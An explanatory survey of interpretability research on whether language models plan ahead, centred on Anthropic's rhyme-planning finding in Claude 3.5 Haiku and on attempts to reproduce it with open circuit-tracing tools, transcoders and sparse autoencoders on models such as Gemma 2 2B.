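# Independent reproductions of internal planning findings in language models and game-playing networks

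## The Claude 3.5 Haiku rhyme experiment and what repeating it requires

A neural network plans internally when it represents something it will produce later and that representation shapes what it produces in the meantime. The question of whether networks plan arises because language models write one word at a time and game-playing networks choose one move at a time. Their output alone rarely answers it. A strong chess move may come from looking several moves ahead or from recognising a familiar pattern, and a model that ends a couplet on a good rhyme may have chosen the word early or at the last moment. Researchers therefore read the network's internal states and change them to see whether the output changes too.

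Early work found look-ahead in a chess-playing network and a plan in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Then *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from Anthropic, picks a rhyme before it writes the line that ends in it. The researchers worked at Anthropic and studied one model with a tool that only Anthropic has, and their most detailed evidence comes from a single couplet. Several researchers have since looked for the same thing in other models, and their results depend a good deal on which part of the finding they tried to repeat.

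### How a language model writes a line

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or marks such as a line break. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, with no draft of the upcoming line at any step.

Claude and the other language models in this line of work are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position, and every layer adds its output to that vector. At the first layer, the vector holds little more than the token's identity. By the last layer, a single matrix multiplication can turn it into scores for the next token.

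Feed-forward layers process the information at a single position, while attention layers move information only from earlier positions to later ones. Suppose the model has written all of the second line except its final word. Attention can fetch the sound of the last word (here and below, the word that ends the first line and sets the rhyme), and the model can then work out a rhyme. Alternatively, attention can fetch a rhyme that the model already worked out at a position in between. Both routes can produce the same text.

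To tell them apart, a researcher needs units to look for. Lindsey and colleagues thought that a single neuron usually takes part in many unrelated functions, so they broke the model's activity into features instead. A feature is one interpretable direction or unit, such as one for the word "rabbit" or a rhyming sound. The features come from a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates a feed-forward layer while using only a few active features at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature can write to all later layers as well as its own. The researchers use the CLT to build an attribution graph, which maps how the features active on one prompt raise or lower each other's activity and affect the output.

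The graph describes a substitute for the model, not the model itself. In the substitute, the CLT approximates the feed-forward layers, and uninterpretable "error nodes" account for the difference. The attention patterns are copied from the original model and held fixed, so the graph doesn't show why the model attended where it did. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on Claude itself.

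Two kinds of intervention recur in this literature. Steering adds a chosen vector or feature to the model's activations while it runs, and negative steering suppresses a feature. Activation patching replaces an internal state with the one from another input, to see whether the output follows. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict some property from a model's activations without changing them. Its success shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, as Sion (2026) argues in *Before the Choice*, a framework for studying how models represent possible futures. Sion also warns that a null result is limited to the probe and examples tested, and does not establish that the model lacks the representation.

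### The carrot couplet

The prompt asks for a rhyming couplet and supplies the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". When Claude 3.5 Haiku outputs the most likely token at each step, it continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise, choosing the rhyme only when it had to write it, without preparing the line for it. In that case, after writing "starving", the model would choose "rabbit" because the word both fits a hungry carrot-eater and rhymes with "grab it". Anthropic reports the same initial guess in its account for general readers.

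The attribution graph, traced back from "rabbit", showed that features for the sound "eet/it/et" were active over the token "it" at the end of the first line. These activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", at the newline, the line-break token between the first and second lines. The candidate features then raised a set of "say rabbit" features just before the final word, and those promoted the word itself. Some other features in the full graph promoted words with an "ab" sound, to match "grab". So the model had two possible endings active before it had written any of the second line.

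That claim was still only about the graph, so the researchers tested it on the model by intervening at the newline. They suppressed the features for the planned words or for the rhyming sound, and injected features for other words and sounds. The probabilities of the final word shifted in the direction the graph predicted.

The sharpest test varied the location of the intervention. Lindsey and colleagues steered at one token at a time, pushing the "rabbit" and "habit" features down and a "green" feature up, and recorded how probable a different final word became. The "green" feature came from a separate poem, where it had played the equivalent planning role, and it responds to the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings. Steering had an effect only at the newline. This is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that the "green" feature just makes the model more likely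 to output "green", because that effect should be strongest right next to the output, and the newline is several tokens earlier. However, the sweep covers only one poem, and the argument for a single special location relies heavily on it.

A planning site is a token position whose internal state both holds information about a later word and causes the model to produce that word. The sweep and the graph together are the evidence for calling the newline Claude 3.5 Haiku's planning site.

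The researchers then tested whether the plan also affects the words leading up to the rhyme. They computed a second graph for the word "like" in the middle of the line, and the same "rabbit" features appeared in it. These features promoted a group of features that are active before comparisons such as "like a", a natural way to get from a man's hunger to a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the transition changed to one that suits "habit". In further experiments, they let the model write the whole line again, drawing 500 samples for each intervention, and the structure of the line changed to reach the new ending.

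Lindsey and colleagues also tested injection beyond the carrot poem. They injected the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. A poem that begins "The silver moon casts its gentle light" normally continues "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, the second line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". With "rabbit", it became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither word rhymes with "light", so the injected plan overrode the rhyme, but the model still wrote a line that led sensibly to the injected word. Other lines fit less well, such as "who tried to be helpful and green" in a verse about a bot named Claude. One "rabbit" injection produced "Soft and slow like a timid hare", which a strict count of final words would score as a failure even though a hare is similar to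 a rabbit.

If each of the 25 poems received both words, 70% is 35 lines out of 50, with a standard 95% interval of about 56% to 81% if the lines are treated as independent. The effect is large even at the bottom of that range, since hardly any poem about moonlight would end on "rabbit" without the intervention. But the figure measures how often the model follows a plan that researchers inserted, and there is weaker evidence about how often it makes its own. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the CLT may have no feature for the planned word in the other poems, or that the model may not always plan. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with the CLT, because in both they find no feature at the newline.

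The authors report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes. They call the selection "undoubtedly a biased sample" and present the cases as existence proofs, evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. They also point out that some agreement between a graph and an intervention is automatic. When they steer a feature, they hold the earlier layers at set values, so effects on features in those layers have to match the graph. They therefore put most weight on what happens to the model's output, which the rhyme experiments measure.

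### Separate claims inside one finding

"Claude plans its rhymes" combines several claims that could be true or false independently. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, a study of small open models, Jacopin (2026) separates three of them: that steering has its effect at a single position, that this position is the newline, and that features for the planned word are active there before the line begins. The experiments on "like" and on whole lines support a further claim, that the model composes the line to lead to that word. The table lists each claim with its evidence and what one would expect from a model that only improvises.

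| Claim | Evidence in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Expectation under pure improvisation |
|---|---|---|
| The effect sits at one position | In the sweep, steering works at one token only | The same, if that token comes just before the rhyme word |
| The position is the newline | The one effective token comes before the line begins | Steering a candidate word at the newline does nothing to the rhyme |
| A representation of the planned word is present there | "Rabbit" and "habit" features are active at the newline | The newline may carry the sound of the last word, but no chosen ending |
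| The model composes the line toward the word | Suppressing "rabbit" changes the transition; injected words reshape whole lines | The words in between stay the same whichever ending is coming |

Finding a single position where steering changes the rhyme is weak evidence of planning on its own. As Jacopin points out, an intervention just before the output can change the rhyme by biasing the next word, and this would also work in a model that never plans. Steering that works only at the final prompt token, the last one the model reads before it produces the rhyme word, is therefore consistent with improvisation. An effect found only at the newline, with six or seven words still to come, is hard to explain that way.

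The other common partial result is finding information about the rhyme that has no effect on the output. A probe may predict the coming rhyme with high accuracy from the newline even though the model doesn't use the newline when it writes the rhyme. Some trace of the sound is expected at that position, because the first line comes before the newline and already determines the sound. The probe may also be detecting only a rhyme family, which is a set of words that rhyme with one another, named by their ending, such as -ight. Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for both the sound and particular words. A model with only sound features at its newline has worked out less of the rhyme in advance.

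The last row of the table separates two kinds of planning. In forward planning, a model forms an internal representation early on that causes a particular word or rhyme to appear several tokens later. In backward planning, it uses that representation to choose the words in between, so that they lead up to the planned one. A model that only planned forward could represent "rabbit" from the newline onward, write the middle of the line without regard to it, and then produce "rabbit" whether or not it fitted. Lindsey and colleagues report both kinds in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although their only direct evidence for a particular intermediate word is one graph and intervention for "like".

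The choice of feature can determine which of these claims a study can test. In the carrot graph, the "rabbit" features at the newline feed separate "say rabbit" features near the end of the line. The researchers found both by tracing back from a word the model had produced. Searching a transcoder for features that strongly push the output toward "rabbit" will mostly turn up the "say rabbit" kind, and steering those at the newline may do nothing even in a model that plans. Jacopin, who had to search this way, says that such a test cannot rule out a plan in features the search never finds.

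### Why nobody outside Anthropic can repeat it exactly

Repeating the experiment exactly would require access to the internal states of Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights Anthropic has not released, and to the same CLT, which has 30 million features and is also private. Readers can explore the published attribution graphs in an interactive viewer, but they cannot compute new ones for Claude or steer the model. Jacopin also notes that Lindsey and colleagues give no numerical steering strength for the rhyme experiments. This is a serious gap because steering that is too weak changes nothing, while too much can ruin the text, so anyone repeating the test has to search for a suitable strength and defend the choice.

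Anthropic could fill these gaps, but Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year toward work with more immediate uses in AI safety. Its main focus used to be decomposing networks into interpretable components and describing how they interact.

Only looser forms of reproduction remain possible. The closest to the original keeps the method and changes the model. A group takes an open model, trains or borrows a CLT for it, looks for planned-word features at the newline and steers them. Finding the same pattern would show that the mechanism is not unique to Claude. A failure would be hard to interpret, because the CLT has changed along with the model. The largest open CLT that Jacopin used has 2.5 million features, a twelfth of Anthropic's number, so a missing "rabbit" feature might only reflect the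 CLT's smaller size. Jacopin calls the work "a stress test rather than a faithful reproduction", because no attribution graphs were available for those CLTs and the features had to come from another source.

Other groups change both the model and the method. They patch the entire residual stream at the newline, or steer with vectors computed from contrasting prompts, so their results do not depend on whether a transcoder contains the right feature. These methods reveal less detail. Patching the newline transfers everything the model stored at that position, so a changed rhyme does not show whether a word, a rhyme family or something else caused the change. But if patching in the newline's whole state from a poem with another rhyme leaves the ending unchanged, a missing transcoder feature cannot explain the result.

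Researchers can also study the same network with a different method. This tests the original result most directly, since only the measurement changes. Outsiders can do this for the chess network, whose weights are public, but only Anthropic can do it for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Any such check of Haiku therefore comes from the company that made the original claim.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic has returned to the rhyme test with new methods, on two later Claude models and briefly on the original one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes several researchers from the 2025 work, tested the carrot couplet on Claude Opus 4.6. The method uses one language model to turn an internal state into a written description and another to turn the description back into a state. The description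 at the newline pointed to an ending on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, converted both versions back into states, and added the difference at the newline alone. With a strong enough push, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the steering worked only about half the time and some of the lines were garbled. Replacing the newline's state outright with the edited version did not change the rhyme on Opus 4.6. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. This is good support for the original result and a hint that Opus 4.6 may store its plan at another layer or spread it over several tokens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic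 published in July 2026, tested a single couplet on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a method that assigns each word in the vocabulary a direction in the residual stream. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the direction for "fight" stood out at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped it for "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme also changed to suit the new plan. However, they made the swap at every position, so the test cannot show whether the newline is special.

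## Open tools for tracing circuits

Researchers outside Anthropic can apply its circuit-tracing method to any model with public weights, provided someone has trained transcoders for it, but they can't trace Claude's circuits. Several groups have written their own versions and tested them on mechanisms that other researchers had already worked out. These tests give some idea of how far to trust an attribution graph of a rhyme.

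### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, start with one prompt and the word the model produces. They run the model once, record its internal states, and build a simpler copy of the computation that holds only for that prompt. As in the carrot graph, transcoder features and error nodes replace the feed-forward layers, and the attention patterns, which set how much each position draws on each earlier one, keep their recorded values. The normalisation factors, which rescale the residual stream before each layer, also keep theirs. The error nodes guarantee that the copy gives the same output as the model on this prompt, so matching outputs are not evidence that the two work in the same way.

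With attention and normalisation fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear, and doubling the first doubles its effect. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what it responds to in the residual stream, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the stream when active. The formula is simplest for per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) breaks the weight of an edge into three parts, and multiplying by the source feature's activation gives its contribution on the prompt:

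A = a × (Jd · e)

Here *a* is the activation of the source feature, *d* is its decoder vector, and *e* is the encoder vector of the target feature. *J* is a matrix that maps a vector from the source's layer and position to the target's, through the residual stream and the frozen attention but not through any other feature. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. In a CLT, the source has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to, and the edge weight is the sum of the results for those layers below the target.

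As an invented example, suppose the residual stream holds only two numbers per position. A "rabbit" feature at the newline has activation 4 and decoder vector (0.5, 1). An attention head at the final prompt token gives the newline a weight of 0.6 and otherwise copies its contents unchanged, so the decoder vector arrives as (0.3, 0.6). A "say rabbit" feature at that token has encoder vector (2, 1). The dot product of these two vectors is 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.2, so the edge from "rabbit" to "say rabbit" is 4 × 1.2 = 4.8.

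The target's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. If the edge from the newline contributes 4.8, a feature for the rhyming sound 1.5 and an error node −0.8, the total is 5.5. With a threshold of 2, "say rabbit" is active. Without the edge from the newline, its input would be 0.7 and it would be inactive. Edges to the output work the same way, with the vector for an output word in place of *e*.

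Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step is pruning. The algorithm ignores the signs of the edge weights and rescales those entering each node so that they sum to 1. To find a node's influence on the output, it multiplies these shares along each path from the node to the output and adds the results. For example, if a node supplies half of a feature's input and that feature supplies 40% of the output's input, that path adds 20% to the node's influence. By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This cuts the number of nodes roughly tenfold and the number of edges roughly 500-fold.

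Ameisen and colleagues describe these thresholds as arbitrary. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes and a looser one left 236, so a weak planned-word feature could be lost at this stage. A person then has to read examples of the text that activates each remaining feature, name the feature and group it with similar ones.

The researchers also checked how well the graphs predict the effect of switching off a feature in the real model. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but got much worse over many layers.

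### Public versions of the method

Anthropic released an open library, circuit-tracer, in May 2025. Participants in the company's Fellows program led the project, together with Decode Research, the group behind Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). The library computes and prunes graphs, displays them in Anthropic's viewer and lets users set features to new values (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, *circuit-tracer*, 2025). It handles models of up to 14 billion parameters, while earlier open tools handled at most 2 billion.

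Hanna and colleagues used it to repeat two of the original case studies on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. In one, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had features for Texas between Dallas and Austin, as Claude's graph did. The researchers then multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set California features to 10 times their normal value. This changed the most likely answer from Austin (44%) to Sacramento (30%), and Austin fell to 9%. In the other case, suppressing features for Spanish text made the model continue a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan in English.

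These reproductions of the two findings are convincing, but they test something easier than rhyme planning. In the Dallas case, the model infers Texas and uses it to produce the next word. A planned rhyme has to persist while the model writes several other words.

The work is not very independent of the original either, since Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen are among its four authors. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wrote a separate open library called Attribute, and the interpretability company Goodfire wrote a version for its own use. Separate code is useful because errors in a shared library affect everyone who relies on it. In January 2026, Decode Research announced a fix for one such error on its *Releases* page. Some transcoders have a skip connection, a linear bypass around their features, and circuit-tracer had left it out when computing error nodes. This made the error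 nodes too large in graphs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 made with these transcoders. Some older graphs that seemed to be mostly error may therefore have contained less error than they showed.

### Goodfire's test on a known mechanism

A stricter test is to run the method where the answer is already known. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien partly worked out how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the second year has to be later than the first. They found neurons in the feed-forward layers that together suppress years earlier than the one in the prompt and promote later ones.

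Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained a CLT with 589,824 features on GPT-2 Small and built a graph for that sentence. For each of the ten most likely outputs, the researchers took the 16 features with the strongest edges to it. They then ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different starting years and computed which years each feature promoted.

The method found several features of the right kind, which respond in ordinary text just before the larger of two numbers. One does so even for a date in Roman numerals. But the mechanism was less clean than the one from 2023. The most influential feature mostly promoted years above 60 whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another contributed only when the starting year was exactly 11. One fairly influential feature promoted small years, the opposite of what the task requires,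 and another promoted even numbers after odd ones.

Goodfire suggests that choosing features from a single prompt, rather than combining many as the 2023 study did, may have let in distractors. The comparison also relies on what each feature promotes in isolation, which sometimes didn't match the text that activated it. For rhyme too, a graph can identify relevant features but give a poor idea of the general rule they implement. A "rabbit" feature from one couplet might be part of a general planning mechanism or a special case like the feature for 11.

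### Tracing with plain neurons

Transcoders can introduce errors of their own, and researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, and Stanford tried doing without them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built graphs from the model's own neurons instead of the features that Anthropic's researchers had chosen. On a test of subject-verb agreement, circuits built from activations inside the feed-forward layers were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the layers' outputs. With a better way of scoring importance, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost completely.

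They then repeated the Dallas case study on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The tracing selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that match the original ones, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, and suppressing "Texas" produced capitals of other states. Steering a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of a set of 50 similar questions.

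The match between the groups is weaker evidence than the steering, because the researchers knew the original categories when they chose 23 neurons out of 257. Still, the result came from a different model, team and type of unit, so the Texas step is unlikely to be an artefact of transcoders. Using neurons also avoids error nodes and the risk that a transcoder lacks a feature, though a plan may be spread over too many neurons to recognise. Like Anthropic, Arora and colleagues freeze attention and normalisation, which limits their graphs in the same way.

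### The joint review of August 2025

*The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a joint review by Anthropic, Decode Research, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, opens with a section by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. It reports that the reimplementations had reproduced "many of the findings" of the original work. The graphs were generally sensible, though some pieces were missing and nobody could interpret others. Because the open models were small, their behaviours were often less "exciting" than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The review's open questions include when models form plans and how they represent them.

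This assessment came from people who had built the tools. Hanna and Ameisen wrote the section on reproductions with one other author. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) adds that Anthropic had spent significant time helping other organisations implement the method properly. That help probably improved the reimplementations, but it also makes them less independent as a check.

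The review reports that in many graphs, error nodes are so common that they block the important paths. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace stops when it reaches one. If the newline's contribution to a rhyme sat mostly in error nodes, the graph would show that something at the newline mattered, but not whether it was a planned word.

Transcoders can also "shatter" geometric structure. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead show a kind of lookup table, with separate features for particular combinations of numbers. A transcoder might also split a continuous space of rhyme sounds into separate words, and a researcher could then mistake the model's general representation of a sound for a choice between "rabbit" and "habit".

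Each graph also describes only one prompt. The review compares it to an execution trace, a record of what a program did on one input. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. To show that a model plans its rhymes in general, a researcher has to combine graphs from many couplets or test the same features across them.

### Fixed attention and rhyme

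An attention head selects earlier positions by comparing the current position with each of them, then copies information from the positions it selects. An attribution graph traces the copying but treats the selection as fixed. This is a particular problem for studying rhyme because only attention can carry the sound of the first line into the second.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this limitation of their graphs with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" because an attention head attends to the word that followed "Aunt" before. The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the head attended to it. They report many cases in which this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

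A rhyme poses a similar problem. In the carrot couplet, some head had to find the last word, "it", rather than "carrot" or "saw", and the graph doesn't show how. In the invented example above, if the head had given the newline a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.6, the edge would shrink from 4.8 to 0.8, the total input would fall to 1.5, and "say rabbit" would not activate. The rhyme depended on whatever raised the weight to 0.6, but the graph would have no edge for that effect.

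A model could therefore have a plan that works partly by directing attention, and its graph would show the plan as weaker than it is or leave it out. A graph with no strong path from the newline is thus poor evidence that the model improvises. Steering and activation patching can detect such a plan if the model can recompute its attention after the change.

OpenMOSS, another research group, has partly remedied this by extending the method with interpretable units for attention. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could compute these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. For each attention unit, the graph lists the pairs of features that made one position attend to another. A rhyme graph lacks this information, which is so far available only for this one small model.

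### Which models have transcoders

The table lists the main open transcoders that work with circuit-tracer. It draws on the list for version 0.5.0 (April 2026) on PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, Decode Research's release notes and, for Gemma 3, Hugging Face's *gemma scope 2 4b it* page. M and B stand for millions and billions of parameters.

| Model family | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
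|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (Google) | 2B | 2B, with 426,000 or 2.5 million features |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 270M, 1B |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 3.2 1B, 3 8B Instruct | 3.2 1B |
| Qwen-3 (Alibaba) | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B | None listed |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | None listed | 20B |

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers the largest models in the table, with per-layer transcoders for models of up to 27 billion parameters. Except for the one for GPT-OSS, the CLTs, which are the kind Anthropic used for the rhyme experiment, cover models of only up to 2 billion parameters. The table lists only per-layer transcoders for Qwen-3, in which researchers have since traced circuits for rhyme.

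Long traces are more likely to break with per-layer transcoders than with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). Per-layer transcoders often represent one idea as a chain of near-identical features, each activating the next, and the trace breaks if any link is missing. Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen, which a CLT reduced to features in a single layer. On one sample prompt, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the input through a CLT's features, compared with 37% for per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. CLTs also did better on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B in the joint review, but it described the per-layer results as "not dramatically worse".

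Anyone who tries to repeat the rhyme result at several model sizes has to change tools, so a difference between a 2B model studied with a cross-layer transcoder and a 14B model studied with per-layer transcoders could come from the tool as well as the size.

Training new CLTs would help, but the computing time rises quickly with size. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor. For 5 million features on the 9B version, they estimate 3,844 hours, or more than five months. Training also requires a lot of data. Saving the activations for a billion tokens from every layer of a 1B Llama model takes over 130 terabytes, according to the joint review, so most groups have to generate them in small batches during training.

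## Planning or improvisation in Gemma-2-2B

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (August 2025), Nainani, Watts and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B on the carrot couplet and on short programming tasks, using dictionaries of features that others had released instead of training their own. They concluded that the model improvises the couplet but plans some of its code. The five authors come from two universities or work independently, and they built their own procedure, so their test is more independent of Anthropic than the reproductions with circuit-tracer.

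### What a sparse autoencoder adds

The researchers used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) where Anthropic had used a transcoder. Instead of imitating a feed-forward layer, an SAE reads a vector and rebuilds the same vector from a few active features. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, write this as two steps:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

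x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here *x* is the model's vector, *f* lists how active each feature is, and *x̂* is the rebuilt vector. The function σ sets most entries of *f* to zero. Each column of *W_dec* is one feature's decoder vector. Training penalises both the error in *x̂* and the number of active features.

An SAE can decompose a vector anywhere in the model, including an attention layer's output, because it doesn't have to imitate a computation. But it only describes what the vector contains. To learn which features caused an output, researchers have to estimate or measure the effect of changing them in the model.

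Nainani and colleagues used one SAE, with 16,384 features, for the feed-forward output of each of Gemma's 26 layers. They name Gemma Scope as the source, but they describe SAEs that keep the 32 most active features and read the output before normalisation. Lieberum and colleagues describe the Gemma Scope SAEs as giving each feature its own threshold and reading the output after normalisation. Anyone repeating the study would need to check which SAEs the code loads.

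### From one token to a verdict

Earlier studies had often used probes to look for a future token at a fixed distance. Nainani and colleagues wanted a test that works at any distance. They take a text the model has already generated, stop at one token, and look for features that were preparing a later one. A planning feature has to pass two tests:

- **Future-token encoding.** The researchers multiply the feature's decoder vector by the matrix that turns the residual stream into token scores. The later token has to be among the top scorers, which in their examples means the top ten.
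- **Precursor influence.** They subtract a multiple of the decoder vector from the residual stream at an earlier position and let the model write on from there. The next token has to change, at least one token between it and the later one has to change, and the later token has to disappear from the output.

The second test makes this a definition of backward planning, because a feature that determined the later word without affecting the words before it would fail that test.

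For a prompt of 100 tokens, there are about 43 million combinations of layer, feature and position (the paper's figure of 4.2 million is too low by a factor of ten). The procedure narrows them down:

1. The researchers estimate how much the next token's probability would fall if they set each feature to zero. They keep the smallest set that recovers at least 60% of the model's original prediction when everything else is zero, usually 20,000 to 30,000 combinations.
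2. From these they keep the features that encode a token the model goes on to write. They group features that share a layer, a position and a later token, with about 50 in a group.
3. They suppress each group at several strengths and check for the three changes.
4. If a group passes, they work back through earlier positions to find where the plan first appears.
5. They test the remaining features just before the later token. Features that affect it only there count as improvisation.

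Features that encode no later token get the label "neither". The researchers use "can't say" when suppression produces nonsense, or when the later token is already in the prompt, since the model may be copying it.

### The carrot couplet

Given the carrot line, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." "Habit" was one of the two endings active in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the newline. Nainani and colleagues ran the procedure on the predictions leading up to the rhyme and found no group of features that passed both tests.

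They then looked by hand at the roughly 26,000 features behind the word "habit". One set responded to sounds such as "/t/" and "/et/", and another to compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must". The features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the end of the line, when the model was about to write that word. Suppressing them did not change the words leading up to it, whereas suppressing a planned word in Claude had. Their working hypothesis is that Gemma combined the sound of "grab it" with the idea of a compulsion just before writing the word.

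The line itself fits that account. "A tasty treat, a crunchy" leads towards a food, so "habit" is an odd next word. A model that had chosen "habit" in advance could have led up to it better. Still, this is one line of a couplet, the only poem for which the paper gives a result.

### Sixty programming tasks

The programming tasks came from MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a set of 974 short Python exercises with tests to check the answers. The instruction-tuned model solved 120 of them when it always chose the most likely token, and the researchers analysed the first 60 of those. They classed 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. They labelled the other 36 "can't say" or "neither", but the paper doesn't give a count for each.

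Because 60% of the tasks were undecided, the 13 and 11 are weak evidence of how often the model plans. The tests also apply to single predictions, but the model switched between planning and improvising within a task, sometimes from one token to the next. The paper doesn't explain how it labels tasks that mix the two.

One planning task was to sort a list of school subjects and their marks by mark. The model had written `return sorted(marks` and continued with `, key=lambda x: x[1])`. Python counts from zero, so the 1 selects the second value in each pair, the mark. Just before the model wrote the comma, a first-layer feature at the word `sorted` already had "1" as its top-scoring token, although no 1 appears in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed the "1" features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma. The result, `sorted(marks)`, sorts by subject name and fails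 the tests. They conclude that the model wrote the comma because it was preparing to write the 1, eight tokens later.

This is suggestive, but the three required changes are not independent. Once the model has closed the bracket, the expression is finished and has no place for a 1. The experiment therefore shows that these features influence the choice between a comma and a bracket, but a feature for sorting by some chosen value, without specifying which number, could have the same influence. A stronger test would replace the "1" features with "0" features and check whether the model still writes the comma but sorts by the first value. Lindsey and colleagues ran this kind of test when they injected "green" into Claude, whereas the Gemma study only suppresses features.

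It also reports no comparison with randomly chosen features. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) made that comparison in a similar experiment on other models and found that setting random features to zero sometimes hurt performance too. Some of the 13 planning verdicts could reflect this kind of general disruption.

Another published example appears to be a false positive. Asked to "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number", the model correctly used the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6. Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for the "2" in this formula back to token 18 of the prompt, the word "find". But at "find", the model had not yet read which number it would have to compute, so the feature there can't be a plan for this formula. Suppressing it still made the model write a wrong recursive solution, which was enough for the example to pass the second test.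 The main text gives the suppressed token as "2", but the appendix gives it as "1", which does appear in the prompt.

The researchers also acknowledge that some features passed both tests even though only one of their ten top tokens appeared later in the text and the others had nothing to do with the task. They suggest that these features mix several meanings and that a stricter threshold could remove them.

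The undecided cases show that the effects of suppression are often hard to interpret. In a task about finding tuples divisible by a number, suppressing features for the word "for" changed the code, but "for" was already in the prompt. In a task about forming the largest number from a list of digits, suppressing features for a minus sign made the model write line after line of quotation marks. That could mean that the suppression removed a plan, or that it was strong enough to disrupt the model's output in general.

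### Base and instruction-tuned versions

Nainani and colleagues tested whether instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests, also teaches planning. They gave the base version of Gemma 2 2B the 24 tasks that had received a verdict.

| Verdict for the tuned model | Tasks | Solved by tuned model | Solved by base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 13 | 13 | 7 |
| Improvisation | 11 | 11 | 11 |
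| Neither verdict | 36 | 36 | Not tested |

The tuned model has perfect scores because the researchers only used tasks it had solved. The base model's six failures are more interesting because they were all on planning tasks. If the failures had fallen at random among the 24 tasks, all six would be on planning tasks only about 1.3% of the time. However, the planning tasks may be harder, and the base model might fail harder tasks for many reasons.

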